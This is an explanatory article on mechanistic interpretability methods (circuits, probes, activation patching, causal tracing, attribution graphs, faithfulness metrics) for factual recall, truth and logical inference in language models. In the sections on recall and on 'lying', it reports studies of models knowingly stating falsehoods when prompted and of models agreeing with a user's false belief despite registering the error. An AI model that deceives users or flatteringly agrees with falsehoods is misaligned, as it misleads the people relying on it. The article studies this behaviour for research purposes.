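# Circuits for factual recall, truth and logical inference in language models

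## What are circuits for facts, truth and logic?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible continuation. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts automatically. No programmer writes down the steps by which the network gets from "The Eiffel Tower is located in" to "Paris". The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover these steps from the trained network. One of its main units of explanation is the circuit, a small set of the network's components, with the connections between them, that is enough to produce the model's behaviour on one kind of task.

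Researchers have looked for the circuits that models use to recall facts, represent whether a statement is true, and draw conclusions from premises. Most of this work uses open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the experiments require reading and changing the numbers inside the network while it runs.

### One prompt through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture in the terms that most circuit research uses. The Eiffel Tower prompt can illustrate the architecture in idealised form.

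The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A rare name such as "Eiffel" may take several tokens. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. At this stage, the vector for "Tower" is the same whether it follows "Eiffel" or "water".

Every token position has its own vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, so information accumulates from layer to layer. A layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

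Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions, and they move it only forwards, from earlier tokens to later ones. For a position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The weights add up to one. The head then adds the following to the residual stream at $i$:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. The attention weights determine where the head takes information from, and the matrices determine what information it carries over. In the example, one head might bring information about "Eiffel" to the position of "Tower", and a head in a later layer might bring the information accumulated there to the final token, "in", where the model makes its prediction. The models studied in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*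 (Pandey, 2026) have between 208 and 5,120 heads each.

An MLP layer transforms one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix and passes each resulting number through a non-linear function that suppresses most low values. The results are the activations of the layer's neurons. The layer then multiplies these activations by a second matrix, so each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the output in proportion to its activation. An MLP layer could store a fact this way. For example, a neuron that becomes active for the Eiffel Tower could add a vector that stands for "Paris".

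*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes a similar idealised case, the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". A head carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", and an MLP layer combines the two into a representation of the person. That representation triggers the stored association with basketball, and another head carries the result to the end of the prompt. Beckmann gives each property a single neuron to make the example easy to follow, but real models are rarely this simple.

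At the last position, a final matrix (the unembedding, $W_U$) converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Since every component has only ever added to the stream, the logits are a sum too:

$$\text{logits} = \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{output})\,W_U + \sum_{\text{MLP layers}} (\text{output})\,W_U + (\text{initial vector})\,W_U$$

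A researcher can therefore calculate how much one head contributed to the difference between the scores of "Paris" and "Rome". But transformers rescale the stream at several points, so the sum holds only if one treats the rescaling as fixed. A component can also affect the scores indirectly, by changing the input to later components, and its own term in the sum doesn't include this effect.

In a real prompt, the components' roles overlap more. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) traces country-and-capital prompts through GPT-2 small, an early model that is tiny by present standards. Two heads, in layers 9 and 10, carry the country's name to the final position. The name becomes noticeable there at layer 9, and the capital becomes more prominent than the name at layer 10. But the layer-9 head also does some of the lookup, since its matrices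 produce some capital cities when given only a country's initial vector.

### Circuits, directions, probes and sparse features

Researchers define circuits by representing the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that takes in its output. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, define the circuit for a task as the minimal subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour on that task. A subgraph is faithful if the behaviour stays the same when researchers ablate (remove or replace) the contributions of everything outside it. According to the paper, a circuit is usually no more than about 5% of the model.

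A "task" here means a set of prompts, a matching set of altered prompts that should change the answer, the expected outputs, and a way of scoring them. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. So a circuit found on prompts about capital cities is a circuit for capital cities, and testing whether it also handles sports or birthplaces takes another experiment. People often refer to "the factual recall circuit" without running that experiment. Researchers also differ in how strictly they use the word "circuit". Pandey, for instance, applies it to a small set of attention heads that perform an analogous computation across several tasks.

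Circuits describe which parts do the work. A different set of concepts describes what the activations represent. If the residual stream has $d$ numbers, its state at any moment is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and many researchers hypothesise that models represent a property as a direction in that space: the further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. The usual recipe for finding a direction is short. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran models of the LLaMA-2 family on many true and many false statements, recorded the residual stream near the end of each statement, and subtracted one average from the other:

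$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

The vector $\theta$ is a candidate truth direction. It also yields a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. For a new statement with activation $x$ (measured from the overall average), the probe computes $\sigma(\theta^{\top}x)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and a value above one half counts as "true". An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information but not that the model uses it, so *From Approximation to Emergence* classes probes as clues and reserves the word "explanation" for claims that have been confirmed by intervening on the model.

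Directions and circuits are partly independent. Pandey points out that the same heads can write along different directions for different tasks. Two tasks can therefore share components without sharing a representation.

Individual neurons are poor units for describing these circuits, because one neuron may take part in representing dozens of unrelated things. This happens because models appear to represent far more properties than they have neurons, by giving the properties directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Superposition works because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension of the space, and because any one text involves few of the properties.

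A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the overlap. It is a second, separate network, and researchers train it on the activations of the first. It has to reproduce each activation vector after passing it through a much larger hidden layer, and it incurs a penalty unless most of that layer is near zero. The outcome is an approximation of the form

$$x \approx \sum_k f_k\, d_k$$

in which only a few of the coefficients $f_k$ are non-zero for any given text. Each $d_k$ is the direction of one sparse feature, a learned unit that is usually easier to interpret than a neuron. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a well-known case from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model by the company Anthropic. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and when researchers forced it to ten times its normal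 maximum, the model declared that it was the bridge. A variant of the tool, the transcoder, learns to reproduce a layer's output instead of its input activations, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists circuit discovery among its uses.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust these features. Beckmann and Queloz list known failures: some features do not generalise beyond the data the autoencoder saw, some split one concept into several or absorb a neighbouring one, and some reflect statistical artefacts. A circuit described in terms of sparse features is open to the same doubts.

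### Recalling, registering and inferring

Completing "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris" is an example of recall. The prompt gives a subject (the Eiffel Tower) and a relation (is located in), and the model fills in the attribute. "Paris" isn't in the prompt, so the model has to get it from its weights. Recall in this sense need not be correct. Beckmann notes that a model can form wrong associations in training, and it retrieves these by the same mechanism as correct ones.

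The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" already names a location, so the model has nothing to fill in. The model registers that the sentence is false if its activations at the end differ from those at the end of "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" in a way that also separates other false statements from other true ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that this difference arises because the model compares the attribute it would have predicted with the one in the text. On that account, registering truth involves recall.

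Inference is the step from "A; if A then B; if B then C" to "C". The letters have no fixed meaning, so the model must rely on the prompt rather than stored facts. *A Implies B* (2024) uses a problem of this kind with distractors. In one version, the model is given the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", along with the facts that A is true, B is false and D is true, and must give the truth value of C. To do so, it must find the rule that ends in C, find the fact that satisfies it, and ignore the rest. Mistral-7B and two Gemma-2 models (9 and 27 billion parameters) wrote a correct proof and answer in 70 to 86% of cases, on somewhat different versions of the problem.

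A model can have a fact available and still state a falsehood. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" In one experiment they kept only questions on which the chance of a wrong answer was below 10% without the instruction to lie and above 90% with it, so ignorance cannot explain the errors. A model can also state a falsehood without being told to lie, as when it agrees with a user who believes that Sydney is the capital. Pandey distinguishes two possibilities in this case: the model does not separate the false belief from a true one, or it registers the error and later components produce agreement anyway. Both produce the same output, which is a good reason to examine the model's internal computation.

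This sort of gap can arise without a user. Marks and Tegmark found that after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B ranked "France" as the most probable country. The association between Paris and France is correct, but here it produces a false sentence. In their set of negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability this model assigned to it was −0.89.

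Validity is also different from truth, since an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) uses examples such as: all canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats. This argument is valid (on the traditional reading, which assumes that canines exist), but its conclusion is false. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had to judge validity without writing out its reasoning, it correctly judged 100% of the valid arguments with true conclusions and 60.9% of those with false ones. On invalid arguments, it was correct 98.0% of the time when the conclusion was false and 67.5% when it was true. So the model partly confuses validity with truth, and anyone who claims to have found a circuit for inference has to rule out that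 the circuit responds to believable conclusions instead.

### What "truth" and "lying" mean in these experiments

"Truth" in this literature usually means agreement with well-attested facts. Marks and Tegmark use only simple, unambiguous and uncontroversial statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and leave out opinions and answers to questions. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" with these statements. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the notion of truth that models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. By that standard, a myth repeated in most of the training text would presumably count as true.

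"Lying" is also mostly used in a thin sense, meaning that the model's output contradicts an internal signal that separates true statements from false ones. Pandey explicitly uses the word without making any claim about conscious knowledge or intent. Huan and colleagues define lying more strongly, as knowingly generating falsehoods to achieve an ulterior objective. But they measure how often the model gives wrong answers when it is prompted to lie or given an incentive to, which fits the thin sense just as well.

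Psychologists and neuroscientists describe some parts of the mind and brain as modules, which are specialised for one kind of task and largely independent of the rest. A circuit that served recall but not inference would partly resemble a module, though the full criteria are more demanding. Standard transformers have no such division built in, so any modules in them would have to develop during training. Hanna and colleagues call such modules emergent.

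## How do researchers show that a component causes an answer?

Calling a set of components a circuit implies that they cause the model's answer. Researchers test this by changing something inside the model while it runs and checking whether the answer changes. Their methods differ in what they change and what they replace it with, and these choices can affect which components they identify.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

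A probe can accurately read truth from the residual stream even if the model doesn't use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. The probe may detect something that only correlates with truth, such as word frequency. Later layers may not use the information even if it is there, because earlier processing leaves things in the residual stream that nothing reads afterwards. A probe with enough capacity can also succeed by fitting noise.

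A control task helps show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own flexibility. The researcher assigns random labels to the inputs, trains the same kind of probe on them, and subtracts the accuracy on random labels from the accuracy on the real property. The difference is the probe's selectivity. If a probe reaches 95% on truth and 90% on random labels, most of its success comes from its flexibility. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the model may represent the property in a form the probe can't detect.

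The logit lens, another way of reading activations, can't show that the model uses the information it contains either. It applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model stopped there, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. If "Paris" comes first at layer 20, it is recoverable there, but later components may not rely on it. The vector at an early layer may also be organised differently from the final-layer vectors that the matrix normally decodes, so a variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer.

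### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention is to remove a component's output and check what the model can no longer do. Later components still need an input, so researchers remove the output by replacing it with something else, usually in one of three ways.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Hanna and colleagues explain that activations are rarely zero in normal operation, so later layers receive an input unlike any in training. If performance drops, the component may have been important, or the unusual input may have disrupted the rest of the network. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset. This is less disruptive, but the average can be a vector that no single prompt produces. Counterfactual ablation uses the component's output on another prompt, so the replacement is always a value the component actually produces.

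Counterfactual ablation is also limited, because it removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. If the researcher swaps "The Eiffel Tower is in" for "The Colosseum is in", a component that responds to the prompt's request for a location does the same thing both times, so the experiment will miss it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB* that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. Their example is indirect object identification, the most studied task in the field, in which a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the counterfactual prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment measures how the model ranks "Mary" above a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

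Activation patching turns this kind of replacement into a systematic search. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in") and save the activations.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt ("The Colosseum is in") and record the output.
3. Run it on the counterfactual prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one from the clean run.

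The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), here the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". Researchers normalise it as follows:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

In an invented example, the logit difference is +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the counterfactual one. With one attention head patched, the difference is 0. Patching the head therefore recovers (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 50% of the difference between the two prompts.

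A 50% recovery does not mean that the head contributes half of the computation, because the recoveries of different components need not add up to 100%. If the model needs two components together to produce "Paris", restoring either one alone recovers nothing, and restoring both recovers everything. If either component is enough by itself, each recovers 100%. It therefore helps to run the experiment in the other direction as well, by placing a counterfactual activation in the clean run. This tests whether the model needs the component, whereas restoring a clean activation tests whether the component is enough to bring the answer back.

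The choice of measure also affects which components researchers find. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer, because researchers who use probability can miss components that work against that answer. The probability of "Paris" is already close to zero on the counterfactual prompt, so a component that lowers it further barely changes it.

### Causal tracing and attention knockout

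Causal tracing is the version of activation patching that Meng and colleagues applied to factual recall in 2022. It doesn't use a second prompt. The researcher adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, typically with three times the standard deviation of such vectors, so that the model can no longer tell what the subject is. The researcher then restores a single hidden state to its clean value and measures how far the probability of the correct answer $o$ rises. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, write this indirect effect as

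$$IE = P_{\text{noised, one state restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o)$$

Researchers repeat this for each layer and token position and average the results over many prompts to map where restoration helps. In Meng and colleagues' map of GPT-2 XL, the MLP layers at the subject's last token stood out.

Zhang and Nanda tested how much that map depends on the noise. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts, replaced each subject with another real one instead of adding noise, and patched the same MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. With real subjects, the peak was weaker by a factor of two to five, depending on how many layers they restored together. They don't conclude that the noise results are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, real replacements gave the sharper peak.

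Zhang and Nanda found some evidence that noise disturbs the model in unintended ways. In GPT-2 small, one attention head in the first layer normally helps with indirect object identification by detecting that a name has occurred before. Under noise, the head seemed to make performance worse, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. The head reads the noised vectors directly, so the noise may have broken the mechanism the experiment was meant to measure. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but they recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise.

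Researchers often restore several adjacent layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that this gives a more sharply concentrated effect than summing the effects of restoring each layer separately. A peak at layer 16 in these maps may therefore reflect the combined effect of the layers around it.

The reverse test starts from the restored state and resets one module's output to its corrupted value, which severs the flow of information through that module. Choe and colleagues ran both tests on several model families. In Qwen and DeepSeek models, restoring early attention outputs had a large effect, but severing the same outputs had very little. They conclude that severing fails to suppress attention properly. The result would also fit information reaching the answer by more than one route, in which case neither test would be flawed.

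Researchers use attention knockout to find the layers where information moves from one token to another. Geva and colleagues used it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Before the softmax, the researcher sets a head's attention score for one pair of positions to minus infinity. The weight $a_{ij}$ becomes zero, and the head spreads its attention over the remaining positions. Researchers usually do this for all heads in a range of layers, since otherwise a neighbouring layer could carry the same information. If the model stops answering "Paris" when the last token can't attend to "Tower" in those layers, information it needed moved between those tokens there. If it still answers "Paris", the conclusion is weaker, because the information may have travelled through a token in between.

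Choe and colleagues use "knockout" more broadly, to mean zeroing everything that the attention or MLP modules of five consecutive layers add at the subject's last token. This is zero ablation of a large part of the model, and it doesn't isolate any connection between tokens.

### Testing connections, and estimating thousands of effects at once

When a researcher patches a head, every later component receives the changed output, so the result mixes all the routes by which the head affects the answer. Path patching separates them. The input of a component $j$ is the sum of the outputs of earlier components (leaving aside the rescaling), so the researcher can change what $j$ receives from component $i$ and leave everything else as it was:

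$$\text{input}_j \leftarrow \text{input}_j - h_i^{\text{clean}} + h_i^{\text{counterfactual}}$$

Researchers can test the connection from component $i$ to component $j$ by patching the output of $i$ that $j$ receives, while all other components still receive the clean output of $i$. If the answer changes, the connection matters. Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC) applies this test throughout the model. It works backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time and deleting every connection whose effect is below a threshold. The remaining connections are the circuit. According to Barez and colleagues, the outcome depends on the threshold and on the order of the tests.

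Each test takes a separate run of the model, and large models have far too many connections for that. Attribution patching replaces the tests with an estimate. If $M$ is the measure, such as the logit difference, and $h$ is a component's activation, then

$$M(h^{\text{clean}}) - M(h^{\text{counterfactual}}) \approx (h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{counterfactual}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}$$

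The left side is the effect that activation patching would measure. The right side subtracts the counterfactual activation from the clean one and multiplies the difference by the gradient of the measure at the clean activation. The same formula applied to single connections is called edge attribution patching (EAP). Two forward runs supply the activations, and one backward run supplies the gradients for every component at once, which makes the method practical for large models. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used it in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* to score every MLP neuron in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They note that the scores only approximate a neuron's causal role, and they then ablated the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons with counterfactual, mean and zero values.

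The estimate assumes that the measure changes linearly between the two activations. Suppose, in another invented case, that the logit difference rises one-for-one with a component's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays constant. If the clean activation is 3 and the counterfactual one is 0, the true effect is 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so attribution patching gives an estimate of zero. The standard remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over points between the two inputs or activations. Here the average gradient from 0 to 3 is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change in activation, 3, gives the correct effect of 1.

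Using integrated gradients (EAP-IG) makes a considerable difference in practice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) kept 5% of each model's edges and measured how much of the behaviour remained, on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is the fully ablated one. With EAP-IG, all 69 circuits scored above 0.3, with a median of 0.90. With plain EAP, 17 of 59 scored below 0.3, and four did no better than the fully ablated model even on the data used to find them.

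Even good estimates for single edges may not produce a good circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains why this happens with methods that average gradients along a path. When the researcher patches all the excluded edges together, the activations no longer follow the path used to compute the scores. The resulting errors are hard to control or even quantify.

### Interventions on directions and sparse features

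The methods so far treat a component's whole output as one thing. For truth, the more interesting question is often whether the model uses one direction, such as the difference between the average true and the average false activation. A researcher can test this by steering, which adds a multiple of the direction $d$ to the activation:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$$

A large $\alpha$ can push the activation outside its normal range, with the same problem as zero ablation. Steering also shows only that the model responds to the direction when someone forces it. To find out whether the model relies on the direction in normal operation, the researcher removes it instead:

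$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{h^{\top}d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d$$

This is projection ablation, and it leaves the part of $h$ perpendicular to $d$. When $d$ comes from a probe, it is also called amnesic probing. If performance on a task falls, the removed information probably contributed to it, though Barez and colleagues warn that the ablation may also remove other concepts. If performance stays the same, there may be another copy of the information elsewhere.

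A researcher can also patch along a direction, replacing only the part of the activation that lies along it with the corresponding part from the other prompt. In 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* by Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how this method can mislead. An invented activation with two numbers, $(a, b)$, shows the problem. The first number is −1 on prompts about Rome and +1 on prompts about Paris, but no later component uses it. Changing the second number would change the answer, but it is 0 on every normal prompt. If the researcher patches from a Paris prompt into a Rome prompt along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the activation goes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The change in the second number flips the answer, even though the model uses neither number to tell the cities apart.

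Makelov and colleagues reported cases of this kind in indirect object identification and in factual recall. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied the following year that some sensible explanations would also count as illusions under the same definition. They attributed the reported cases to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The two sides still disagree about what to call an illusion, but the example suggests checking a direction by patching the whole activation as well. Patching the whole activation from the Paris prompt would give (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged. A direction is suspect if patching it has an effect that patching the whole activation does not.

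Attribution graphs work with sparse features. To build one, researchers replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network whose sparse features read the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. For a single prompt, the direct influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} z_s \; (v_t^{\text{in}})^{\top} J_{\ell}\, v_{s,\ell}^{\text{out}}$$

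Here $z_s$ is how active the source is, $v_{s,\ell}^{\text{out}}$ is the vector it adds at layer $\ell$, $J_{\ell}$ describes how that vector reaches the target's position through attention and the residual stream, and $v_t^{\text{in}}$ is the vector the target uses to read its input. To isolate direct influence, researchers hold the attention patterns and the rescaling fixed and block the routes through other MLP features.

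The nodes of an attribution graph often have a readable meaning, unlike whole MLP layers, and researchers have used these graphs to follow how a model chains two facts. But each graph describes only one prompt. It doesn't show why a head attended to particular tokens, because the attention patterns are held fixed. It may also miss part of the mechanism, because the transcoder only approximates the MLP layers. An attribution graph is therefore best treated as a detailed hypothesis, which researchers can test by changing the features in the original model.

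### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

A component or circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour suffers without it, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour with everything else ablated. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{circuit ablated})}{M(\text{full model})} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{all else ablated})}{M(\text{full model})}$$

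Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. If it answers 18% correctly with the circuit ablated, the circuit's necessity, the share of accuracy lost, is 0.8. If it answers 81% correctly with only the circuit intact, the sufficiency, the share of accuracy kept, is 0.9. Both scores should be compared with those for random sets of components of the same size, because ablating components anywhere in a network tends to lower accuracy. Barez and colleagues add a score for specificity, the effect on the target behaviour as a share of the effects on all the behaviours tested. This score can be low even when necessity is high, for example if a circuit is necessary for recalling capitals only because the model needs it to produce any English.

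Faithfulness is the usual score for a whole circuit. Mueller and colleagues define it as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full model, $C$ the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. If the full model scores +4, the fully ablated one −4 and the circuit +3, the faithfulness is 7/8. The word is not quite standardised. This formula measures only sufficiency, while other researchers, including Barez and colleagues, call a circuit faithful if it is necessary as well. They also report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

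It is hard to show that a component is necessary, because models can compensate for damage. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues worked out a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, in which a few "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. When they knocked these heads out, the model still mostly favored the right name, because other heads that had contributed little before took over. They called these backup name movers. A year later, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model, a later one compensated, which they named the hydra effect. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training, so dropout cannot explain the effect.

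A small drop after ablation doesn't show that a component played no part in the answer, and removing components one by one can underestimate the importance of all of them. Removing them in combination would solve this in principle. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, note that a complete account would need an intervention on every subset of the components, or $2^n$ runs for $n$ components, which is infeasible for any real model.

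A circuit's sufficiency score depends on what replaces the rest of the model, so it means little unless the ablation method is reported with it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examined published circuits and found that apparently minor changes in the ablation method could change the scores a great deal. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit research, compared circuits found by three variants of edge attribution patching on the same indirect-object task. All three circuits had a perfect recovery score under patching, but they scored 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22 when everything outside them was set to zero. The circuit that scored 0.22 overlapped most with the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand.

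A high score also doesn't show that a circuit is the only one, so "the circuit for this task" usually means one circuit that a particular method found. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough to enumerate the candidate circuits. They found that several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could support more than one interpretation. Larger models trained on richer tasks may leave less room for alternatives, but nobody can check this by enumeration. In GPT-2 small, however, *CircuitKIT* reports an equally faithful circuit that shares no heads with the established one.

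### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) tests competing methods on the same prompts, counterfactuals and models. Its circuit track uses indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. None of these tasks tests recall of an attribute from a subject and a relation, although the science questions require some knowledge.

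Each method ranks the model's components or connections. The benchmark then builds circuits $C_k$ of different sizes, where $k$ is the share of edges kept, and computes two scores:

$$CPR = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad CMD = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert\,dk$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, measures how well a circuit does the task, so higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best. The table gives CMD for indirect object identification, all with counterfactual ablation. The last column shows how well each method picks out the true edges in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

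| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Activation patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG over inputs performed best on average across tasks. Surprisingly, exact patching of each edge did much worse on Qwen and on the known circuit than methods that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since the method is slow. They also mention that it tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once. Attribution patching also tests edges separately, so the second reason can't explain the gap by itself. The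 choice of ablation also made a large difference. On GPT-2 small, EAP scored 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.03 with counterfactual values, partly because the benchmark also uses counterfactual values to evaluate the circuits.

A second track tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a given variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The best method was distributed alignment search, the kind of method that Makelov and colleagues criticised. It trains directions so that patching along them has the predicted effect. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the raw numbers of the activation vector. For the answer token in science questions on Gemma-2, patching produced the predicted output in an average of 88% of cases across layers with trained directions, 82% with selected raw numbers and 70% with sparse features.

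Later entries have improved the scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. One team averaged several methods, which raised CPR for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small from 1.85, the EAP-IG result, to 2.43. Another team dropped edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts. This slightly improved CMD on several tasks but worsened it from 0.14 to 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama.

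By September 2026, Arora and colleagues led the benchmark's leaderboard with Matryoshka attribution, which had an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. Their method learns a ranking of components directly. At each training step, it picks a random budget $k$, mostly keeps the $k$ highest-ranked components, blends counterfactual values into the others, and adjusts the ranking so that the model retains its answer. Because $k$ varies, the same ranking has to work for circuits of every size.

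A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a faithfulness of 1 throughout, and so a CPR of 1. A score of 5.6 is possible because some circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when a method leaves out components that work against that answer. Faithfulness up to 1 can contribute at most 1 point of the 5.6, so most of the lead over the runner-up comes from circuits exceeding the full model. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which presents a rival method, separates the two parts of the score for this reason. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and add that half of the CPR range covers circuits containing more than half of the model, which are of little interest to anyone looking for a small mechanism. They propose a replacement that counts how often the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one and gives small circuits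 more weight. Of the benchmark's own scores, CMD is more relevant to how a model recalls a fact or draws a conclusion, because the aim there is to explain what the model does, including its mistakes.

All of this assumes that the more faithful of two circuits is the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested this on pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same discovery method. When counterfactual values came from other prompts, a faithfulness measure based on the model's full output distribution scored the worse circuit higher in 13 to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. The rate was lower, between 2.5 and 16%, in models with a built-in known circuit.

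## How does a model turn a subject and a relation into an answer?

Most researchers start from the same account of how a model completes a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by". Early MLP layers add information about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token. Attention heads bring information about the relation to the prompt's final token, and later heads then take the right attribute ("Apple") from the subject's last token. This account comes mainly from experiments on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. Later work has complicated it, and some newer models may not fit it.

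### MLP layers as key-value memories

The account builds on a way of reading the MLP layer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the layer (without its bias terms) as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = f(xK^{\top})V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input at one token position and $f$ is the non-linear function. The key $k_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron $i$, and the value $v_i$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the output. An MLP layer returns a weighted sum of the values of all neurons whose keys match the input to some degree, whereas a dictionary returns one entry for each key.

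Geva and colleagues tested this reading on a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons, collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. For example, a neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

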